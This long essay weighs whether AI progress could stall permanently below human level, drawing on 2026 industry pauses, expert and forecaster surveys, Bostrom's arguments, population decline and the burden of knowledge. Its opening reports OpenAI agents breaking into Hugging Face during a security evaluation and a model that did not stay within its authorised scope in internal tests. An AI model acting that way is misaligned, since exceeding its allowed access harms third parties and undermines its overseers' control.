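Companies chose to stop some AI development in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring. In September, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

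Developers chose these pauses, though a chart of public releases could make them look like a technical stall. In a stall, developers train new systems that are no better than earlier ones. In these cases they either stopped training or held back a model they had already built, and progress could resume when they changed their minds. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, while Amodei was calling for restraint.

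Safety work can also slow progress without a pause. OpenAI says monitoring can use about 20 per cent as much computing as the agents being monitored. This leaves less computing for other work, as having fewer chips would, but it is not evidence of how hard the remaining problems are.

### The two ceilings in the light of the data

Judging by data up to late 2026, the tasks most likely to keep AI permanently below human level are choosing research directions, judging results and having original ideas. A sceptic could have listed a much wider range of tasks in 2023, when the best systems could manage only a few minutes of programming. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following year, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

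There are also a few signs of progress where AI is weakest. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2, released about two months later, some of those who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still attributed every idea to people. These are a few recollections from one company, and they are much weaker evidence than the gains in coding. A permanent barrier in research judgement remains possible, but a barrier to long and difficult technical work in general now looks unlikely.

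Most of these measures could not detect a ceiling at human level. Time horizons use human working time as their unit, and AI cannot outscore people on a game that every person can solve. Rodriguez mentions that in 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, which suggests that AI can at least add to what human experts manage alone. AI is already faster than people at many tasks but worse at others. If its abilities stopped improving, they would probably stop at different levels, some well above human level.

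The number and speed of AI agents may matter as much for research capacity as the limit on their ability. By October 2026, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index has been only slightly faster than Epoch AI's longer trend, perhaps because the extra work has not had time to show up in new models, or because people still have to direct and check it. Agents that could also direct and check the work as well as a good human researcher would remove that last limit.

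## What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys show how many experts doubt that anyone will build human-level AI, but they can't establish how hard it is to build. The answers vary by decades, partly because each survey defines human-level AI differently.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research that found their accuracy persisted over several years, but nobody has yet been able to check whether it extends to forecasts decades ahead.

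In April and May 2026, the panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, running the system can cost up to five times as much as employing a person.

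The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of it happening before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives at some point, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying the two median answers gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may not be consistent with each other. Hanson expects innovation to pause in about forty years, so on these figures AGI would probably come first.

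### What the other 20 per cent contains

The remaining 20 per cent covers more than a plateau. It also includes futures in which somebody builds AGI in 2110, governments ban it, a war destroys the industry, the best system costs six times as much as a person, or AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does. Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22.3 per cent said it already did and 3.9 per cent said nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

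Even if AI permanently stayed below human level, a plateau would also require research capacity to keep shrinking.

The chance of a plateau could also be higher than 20 per cent, because progress could level off even if the panel declares that AGI exists. A system can meet the panel's definition while people still do a tenth of the tasks in every office job and all the physical work. If those tasks included choosing what to research, and machines could never learn them, the number of people would still limit progress.

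### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. About 10 per cent of those invited replied.

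The table compares its results with those of the panel and of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The Metaculus dates come from its question list as of July 2026.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
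| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | The first general AI system | 2032 |

The 56-year gap between the answers to the two AI Impacts questions is very hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job made up of those tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Because the forecast date moves by half a century when the question changes, it can't be precise evidence of how hard human-level AI is to build.

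The sample may also be biased. Researchers who expect AI to succeed may be more likely to enter the field and answer surveys about it, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses. On the other hand, AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

The survey instructions matter more than either bias for the question of a stall. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. A researcher who expected falling birth rates to shrink science after 2060 would have had to set that belief aside. The results are evidence about how hard it is for a working research community to build human-level AI, but not about whether that community will last long enough to do so.

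The analysis also assumes that human-level AI will eventually be built. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's answers, which always approaches 100 per cent. Even if a researcher thinks the chance of success will level off at 60 per cent, the fitted curve keeps rising.

An early question from the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem. It offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, but no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. The institute later revised its report after readers objected that it had misinterpreted the answers, according to updates to its *Introducing LEAP*.

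### Recent forecasts have probably been too slow

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. If researchers had correctly anticipated the pace of progress, each new forecast should have been about as likely to be later than the previous one as earlier. All three changes were to earlier dates, which suggests that researchers underestimated progress.

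But different people answered each time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can shift because the group has changed, even if nobody has changed their mind. It therefore follows individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking many of the same people again. It uses a ten-level scale of social impact, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average level expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts in the 2026 survey still gave about a 30 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than that of credit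 cards. That outcome would greatly disappoint investors, but it would leave decades for further research.

The panel's short-range forecasts may also prove too cautious. Panel members forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of the experts' median of 3.4 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, but if the recent pace of one doubling every four months continued, AI would get from 3 hours to 8 in less than six months.

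This pattern is a reason to expect human-level AI, if it is possible, sooner than the median forecasts suggest. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will permanently stall below human level, because AI could improve faster than anyone expected and still stop short of it.

### Hanson's survey of AI subfields

From around 2012, Robin Hanson informally asked about a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He asked about the past to avoid relying on guesses about the future. The researchers typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

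This approach has the advantage that people know their own subfield better than AI as a whole, and the past better than the future. But the extrapolation holds only if progress continues at the same speed. At that speed, AI would have covered in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 only another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance. The gains in language, programming and mathematics are very hard to fit into so small a share.

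The researchers had also judged each subfield separately, whereas a few general methods then moved many subfields forward at once.

Hanson's forecast could still prove right if some essential subfield remains slow, because human-level AI has to do everything humans can. Robots that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, might take far longer than systems that write software. His survey may also be a better guide to a world where AI has stalled than to the present one. The researchers he surveyed were describing decades in which AI had little money and computing power, and progress might return to something like that pace if both stopped growing.

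### Doubt about a method

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so fewer than 475 people may have answered this one. About 20 per cent of the 475 were students, and 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation (AAAI, 2025).

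Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, explained his doubts in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Today's models are huge circuits that pass information in one direction. Russell argues that such circuits need an enormous number of parts to represent some concepts even roughly, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps in what they learn. His example is Go programs that beat champions but lose to ordinary players who exploit those gaps.

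If Russell is right, researchers need a different design. Respondents' suggestions, according to Live Science, included reasoning models, which spend more computing time on each question, and probabilistic programming, which builds uncertainty into a program's calculations. AAAI's chapter on robots and other AI with a physical body says there seem so far to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level performance or beyond. The large majority who doubt the current method may therefore still think human-level AI is achievable.

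The Cybernews survey shows the same thing within a single group. Of the 103 researchers, 52.4 per cent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 per cent said it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 19 researchers must hold both views.

Some of the reasons for pessimism in 2025 were soon out of date. Live Science reported that some respondents cited levelling test scores and the absence of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and scores on much harder tests rose steeply over the following year. Developers also changed their methods, using far more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so these gains don't prove the 76 per cent wrong. But they do show that doubts about one method are a poor basis for predicting a long delay.

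### Whether anyone has asked about "never"

No published survey appears to ask AI researchers how likely a technical barrier is to keep AI below human level forever, although surveys have asked a few similar questions.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, or answered "never". Someone who answered "never" for 90 per cent could still have put the chance at 85 per cent, so the answer does not identify people who believe that some barrier will prevent human-level AI. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

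Cybernews' 3.9 per cent is closer, but it represents only four of 103 researchers. It also measures how many are sure that AGI is impossible, which could be very different from the average probability they give to that outcome. If all 103 thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a permanent barrier, none would have reason to choose "cannot be built".

In the same survey, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6 per cent for superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Some researchers therefore seem to think that existing methods could match people but not greatly surpass them. A ceiling at human level would not by itself stall research.

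### Judgements on stagnation itself

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether the world economy might grow by at least 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. He found this plausible if AI automated enough work, including research. He also found stagnation plausible, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find. He was reviewing growth rates in this century, so he did not try to distinguish a slowdown from a plateau.

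William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. He treated it as a serious risk and thought it could last for centuries. The main reason to expect a shorter stagnation is that a single society could restart growth for everyone. MacAskill worried that the world might end up with one shared culture, which would make such a restart less likely.

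If twenty independent societies each have a 5 per cent chance per century of restarting growth, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given century is 64 per cent. If they share the same culture and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 5 per cent. The length of a stagnation may therefore depend as much on cultural diversity among societies as on their population.

Davidson and MacAskill have both since written mainly about how AI could speed up progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden think that once AI can fully automate research on AI software, there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)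 that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Davidson and MacAskill now work at the same research organisation, Forethought, so their two changes of mind are not independent. The newer papers assume AI that can do research, so they don't address the earlier worry.

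## Arguments about whether a technical barrier could be permanent

No survey has measured how likely researchers think a permanent barrier is, so the case for one depends on argument. Bostrom set out the main possibilities in 2009, though he doubted all of them. His "posthuman" condition is broader than human-level AI, because people could also reach it through drugs or genes that make them much cleverer, or through computers that run copies of human minds.

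### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom finds it hard to believe that technology will plateau at today's level, partly because engineers can already describe advances that nobody has made yet. Such a plateau would also mean that one of the fastest periods of change in history had just ended for good. If technology does level off, it will probably do so after much more progress. He considers whether physical impossibility, technical difficulty or a decision to stop could cause that later plateau.

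He sees nothing in physics that rules out a radically more capable civilisation. The intelligence needed for human-level AI is physically possible, because the brain is a physical object that already has it.

Physics limits particular technologies. Electric motors and hydroelectric plants already turn around 90 per cent of the energy they receive into useful work, so no inventor can double their efficiency. If most technologies came this close to their limits, progress would level off because little would remain to invent. But a civilisation that had nearly run out of possible inventions would already have built human-level AI, since that is one of them.

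Difficulty would cause a permanent plateau only if nobody could divide the work into feasible steps, because even a long series of feasible steps can eventually be finished. The barrier would also have to block every route to radically greater abilities. If human-level AI proved too complex to build but biologists learned to raise human intelligence, technology would still advance past the plateau, and the more intelligent people might then build the AI.

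Bostrom generalises this into his Technological Completion Conjecture, under which people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research does not effectively cease. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. He admits that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible yet stay out of reach however long people worked on it.

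### When the effort runs out

The claim that people would build human-level AI "given enough time" assumes that they would do enough research in that time. Suppose human-level AI is 1,000 steps away and each step takes today's research workforce a year. If the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all its future work will total only 100 years' work at today's scale. It would therefore never get past the hundredth step, even though the other 900 are feasible.

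This doesn't contradict Bostrom's conjecture, which applies only if research never effectively ceases. If the workforce keeps shrinking, research effectively ceases, even though there is never a final day of work.

The plateau now depends on the assumption that population keeps falling, which has nothing to do with how hard AI is. That assumption is also very demanding, because a world population that fell by 1 per cent a year would shrink to a single person in about 2,300 years. Humanity can therefore survive only if the decline stops at some point, perhaps because groups with high fertility come to make up most of the population.

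Suppose the research workforce stabilises at a tenth of today's size after 230 years. By then people will have completed 90 of the year-long steps, and the other 910 will take another 9,100 years. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they really mean that a technology will never arrive, even in 10,000 years. This society would succeed within that time. A plateau could be permanent while people survived only if they made no progress at all, for instance because they forgot things as fast as they discovered them.

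### Complexity

A barrier that nobody can cross step by step could be permanent even if the population did not shrink. Bostrom mentions two writers whose work might support the idea of such a barrier, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that attempts to make a complex system safer often backfire because each safeguard adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Bostrom gives the example of a guarded site where each guard has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for an attacker. The chance of at least one traitor is 10 per cent with ten guards and 63 per cent with a hundred.

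Yet airliners have become far more complex and far safer since the 1970s, so engineers can sometimes overcome the problem. Perrow was also writing about accidents in systems that people had already built, so his argument better supports the worry that people will build human-level AI but never make it safe enough to use. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a small example of this, though the company released a successor within two months.

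Lanier's argument is about the difficulty of building software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by Edge in 2000, he complained that software "breaks before it bends". A laptop he once owned took an hour to index his files, but a much faster one ten years later needed all night. He had more files by then, and the work of indexing grows faster than the number of files. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. As programs get larger, old code that nobody dares to remove makes every change harder. Lanier left open whether programmers cause these problems or they are intrinsic to software.

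If software's brittleness is intrinsic, software might reach a size beyond which nobody can improve it. Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), a response to an essay by Jaron Lanier, objects that living things are brittle too. A single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. Evolution still produced brains, so some brittleness does not rule out intelligence.

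A stronger objection comes from how developers now build AI. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network in small steps, in whatever direction reduces its errors, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This works because a small change in the numbers usually changes the output only slightly. It is a form of trial and error, and Bostrom's barrier would have to prevent trial and error from working. Lanier also doubted that faster chips could make up for bad software without new ideas. He may still be right, but needing new ideas is an ordinary research problem.

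### The burden of knowledge

Research might also stall because each generation has more to learn before it can make new discoveries. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man*, he finds that inventors have become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

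The average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their celebrated work rose by six years over the twentieth century, according to Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011). They did not make up for the later start by achieving more when they were older, so the productive part of an innovator's life is getting shorter, as Jones (2010) points out in *Age and Great Invention*.

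If researchers start at 30 and retire at 65, a six-year delay shortens their careers by 17 per cent. If the starting age kept rising by six years a century, training would take up the whole career in a little under 600 years, and progress would stop even with a constant population. This is the most direct way that the growth of knowledge could cause a plateau.

No researcher has to know everything, because researchers can divide a subject into narrower specialities, and a good theory often replaces many separate facts that students used to memorise. Computers are also good at storing and finding what others have learned. The burden of knowledge would become a barrier only if some discovery required one person to understand more than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and no machine could help. It should not count as an extra reason for pessimism in the growth models, because past estimates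 of β already include any effect it has had on research productivity.

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, argues that experts know a great deal that they have never written down and sometimes couldn't. For example, a detailed recipe and a good kitchen don't make a novice into a cook. An AI system trained on text may therefore lack much of what a laboratory technician or a manager knows.

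Tacit knowledge could plausibly keep AI below human level for a long time. But cooks learn by cooking, and the essay accepts that AI might learn by doing too. The obstacle would be permanent only if machines could not learn from practice, or if people never let them practise in the relevant jobs.

### Diminishing returns above human level

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and chips are approaching physical limits. He also thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

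One of his examples is medicine. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Some of that fall reflects stricter testing rules, so the figures probably overstate how much harder the science became.

His most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance.

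However, whether progress is linear depends on the scale, and steady gains in chess ratings can mean large gains in results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many game points. If each doubling of computing adds 50 rating points, eight doublings give a program a 400-point lead over an opponent it used to match.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so his arguments, even if correct, do not show that there is a barrier below that level. Diminishing returns also do not imply a ceiling above it, since they may only slow progress.

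A common reply is that diminishing returns will seriously slow AI only when it is far above human level. Suppose a group of AI researchers takes a year to halve the cost of running itself. The same budget then pays for twice as many of them, so the next halving takes six months and the one after takes three. If this pattern continued, even an endless series of halvings would take only two years in total. Nobody expects this to happen literally, because each halving is likely to be harder than the last, but the argument is that the added difficulty will take a long time to outweigh the gain from having more researchers.

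How long the series of halvings would take depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If each halving takes more than twice as much work as the one before, each one also takes longer. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI efficiency implies 1.9 times as much work, just below that threshold. The second halving would then take more than eleven months, and the whole series about 21 years. Because that estimate is so uncertain, current data don't show that progress would accelerate far beyond human level.

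There is better evidence that human level is not itself a ceiling. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, fit through the birth canal and learn everything within one lifetime, and none of these limits applies to a data centre. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago and kept improving. Humans are also the first species able to ask how intelligent a mind can be, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were already at the maximum. But chess programs can learn by playing themselves millions of times. Research can't be practised that quickly, because experiments can only run as fast as the processes they study.

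### Other routes to greater research capacity

Even if some barrier kept AI below human level, people could try to increase research capacity in other ways. To prevent a stall, these methods would only need to keep making up for the fall in the number of researchers.

Brain emulation, which would produce Bostrom's "uploads", avoids the problem of designing intelligence. Bostrom explains that a finer scan and more computing power can partly replace an understanding of how the brain works. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 nerve cells in a small worm in 1986, but still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer. In 2024, researchers published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 nerve cells. A simulation based on it correctly predicted which cells take part in tasting and feeding, so a wiring diagram does reveal some of what a brain does.

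A human brain has about 600,000 times as many nerve cells as the fly's. Emulation would fail permanently if scanners never became fast and cheap enough for a brain that size, or if scans could not capture something essential about how the cells behave. Cost could also prevent it. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain, including the electrical activity inside each cell, might take 10^22 FLOP per second. Today's chips would need about 10 gigawatts to do that for one emulated person, and if chip design stopped improving, emulation might never be worth the money.

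Embryo selection is closer to practical use. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that this would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average with the technology of the time. If genetic predictions improved enough to explain 10 per cent of the variation in IQ, the best of ten embryos would average about 5 points more than its siblings.

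An average gain of five IQ points would raise the share of people with an IQ above 130 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. A population that falls by 1 per cent a year loses 26 per cent in a 30-year generation. If research depended mainly on the number of very able people, and all parents chose embryos this way in every generation, selection could more than offset the decline. But IVF accounts for less than 3 per cent of American births, several countries forbid selection for non-medical traits, and an intelligent child may not become a researcher. This route would fail only if genetic prediction stayed weak or most parents everywhere kept refusing embryo selection.

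Drugs meant to improve adult thinking look less promising. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to solve packing problems. On the drugs, they tried harder but chose their moves less well. Schooling works better. A 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of school raised IQ by 1 to 5 points, but people can spend only a limited number of years in school.

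Slower ageing could relieve that constraint. Bostrom notes that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. Even retiring at 100 would double the productive career of a researcher who starts at 30, provided they stayed inventive. Enhancement would fail as a route if biologists never found a way to slow ageing or improve the adult brain.

Improving research institutions requires no new science. In a 2018 survey, American academics with federal grants said they spent 44 per cent of their research time on administration. If universities and funders halved that, the time left for research would rise by nearly 40 per cent. In the example where the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, this would raise the ceiling on technology from 1.59 times today's level to about 1.73.

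Funders can also change what scientists attempt. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2011 that biologists whose funder gave them long grants and tolerated early failure produced influential papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists on ordinary grants. People's brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, so nearly all progress since then has come from more people, better tools and better organisation. Reforming institutions would still not prevent a plateau if worthwhile reforms ran out while the workforce kept shrinking.

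Unrelated technical barriers are unlikely to block all four of these routes. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 6 per cent. But the routes depend on the same researchers and wealth, so a shrinking workforce could leave all four unfinished even if none were impossible. Here too, population is a stronger reason than technical difficulty to think a plateau is plausible.

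### Whether stagnation has ever been global

China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) had movable type, gunpowder weapons and compasses for navigation, but it did not go on to have an industrial revolution. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2018 that China's income per person was lower in 1800 than around the year 1000, even though its population had roughly tripled. More people therefore do not guarantee faster progress. But people further west also used and developed printing, gunpowder and the compass, so eight centuries without sustained growth in China did not stop progress elsewhere.

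Rome's decline was similarly local. Lead pollution from Roman silver smelting, preserved in Greenland's ice, fell sharply in the second century and took more than 500 years to return to its earlier level. During those centuries, people in China improved papermaking and Indian mathematicians developed the decimal system with a zero. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that such collapses happen because societies keep adding officials, armies and colonies until the extra complexity uses more resources than it brings in. Bostrom replies that this theory explains collapse and would need changes to explain why a society might level off.

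The closest thing to a lasting worldwide stagnation was in the early Stone Age, when early humans made stone hand axes to much the same basic design for over a million years across Africa and large parts of Europe and Asia. They lived in small, scattered groups, and most belonged to species with smaller brains than ours. Stagnation on that scale is therefore possible, but it happened under conditions that even a severe population decline would not quickly restore.

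In recorded history, when research stagnated in one society, there were always outsiders to continue it. But research is now a single worldwide activity, and birth rates are falling on every continent, so the next stagnation could be the first to affect every advanced society at once, leaving no outsiders to take over. There is no historical precedent to show how long that would last.

### A decision to stop

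Humanity could also stop on purpose, but Bostrom thinks a ban would face several obstacles. Enough people would have to want it, despite the military and commercial value of new technology. They would have to enforce it in every country, including in secret laboratories. And it would have to last for tens of thousands of years, because a ban that ended after three centuries would only cause a delay.

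Countries sometimes refuse a technology that works. The Gradient points out that nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s, and that trains on the London Underground still have drivers although the technology to replace some of them has existed for decades. But these refusals are usually local, and they can be reversed. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building many new ones. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

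Small chances of failure add up over such long periods. If a worldwide ban had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each century, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

A world government with near-total surveillance could make the risk much smaller, and Bostrom accepts that such a system, if very stable, might keep technology at the same level for a long time. He adds that such powerful surveillance or control might itself transform human life, in which case the ban would cause the kind of change it was meant to prevent.

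If research capacity is shrinking, even a temporary ban could prevent human-level AI permanently. Suppose human-level AI needs 50 years of work by today's number of AI researchers, and that number falls by 1 per cent a year. If they started now, they would succeed in about 69 years. If governments banned the work for 70 years and the field kept shrinking at the same rate, all the research that could ever follow would add up to slightly less than 50 years' worth at today's level. Human-level AI would then stay out of reach unless the number of researchers started to grow again, even if governments had intended the ban as a temporary precaution.
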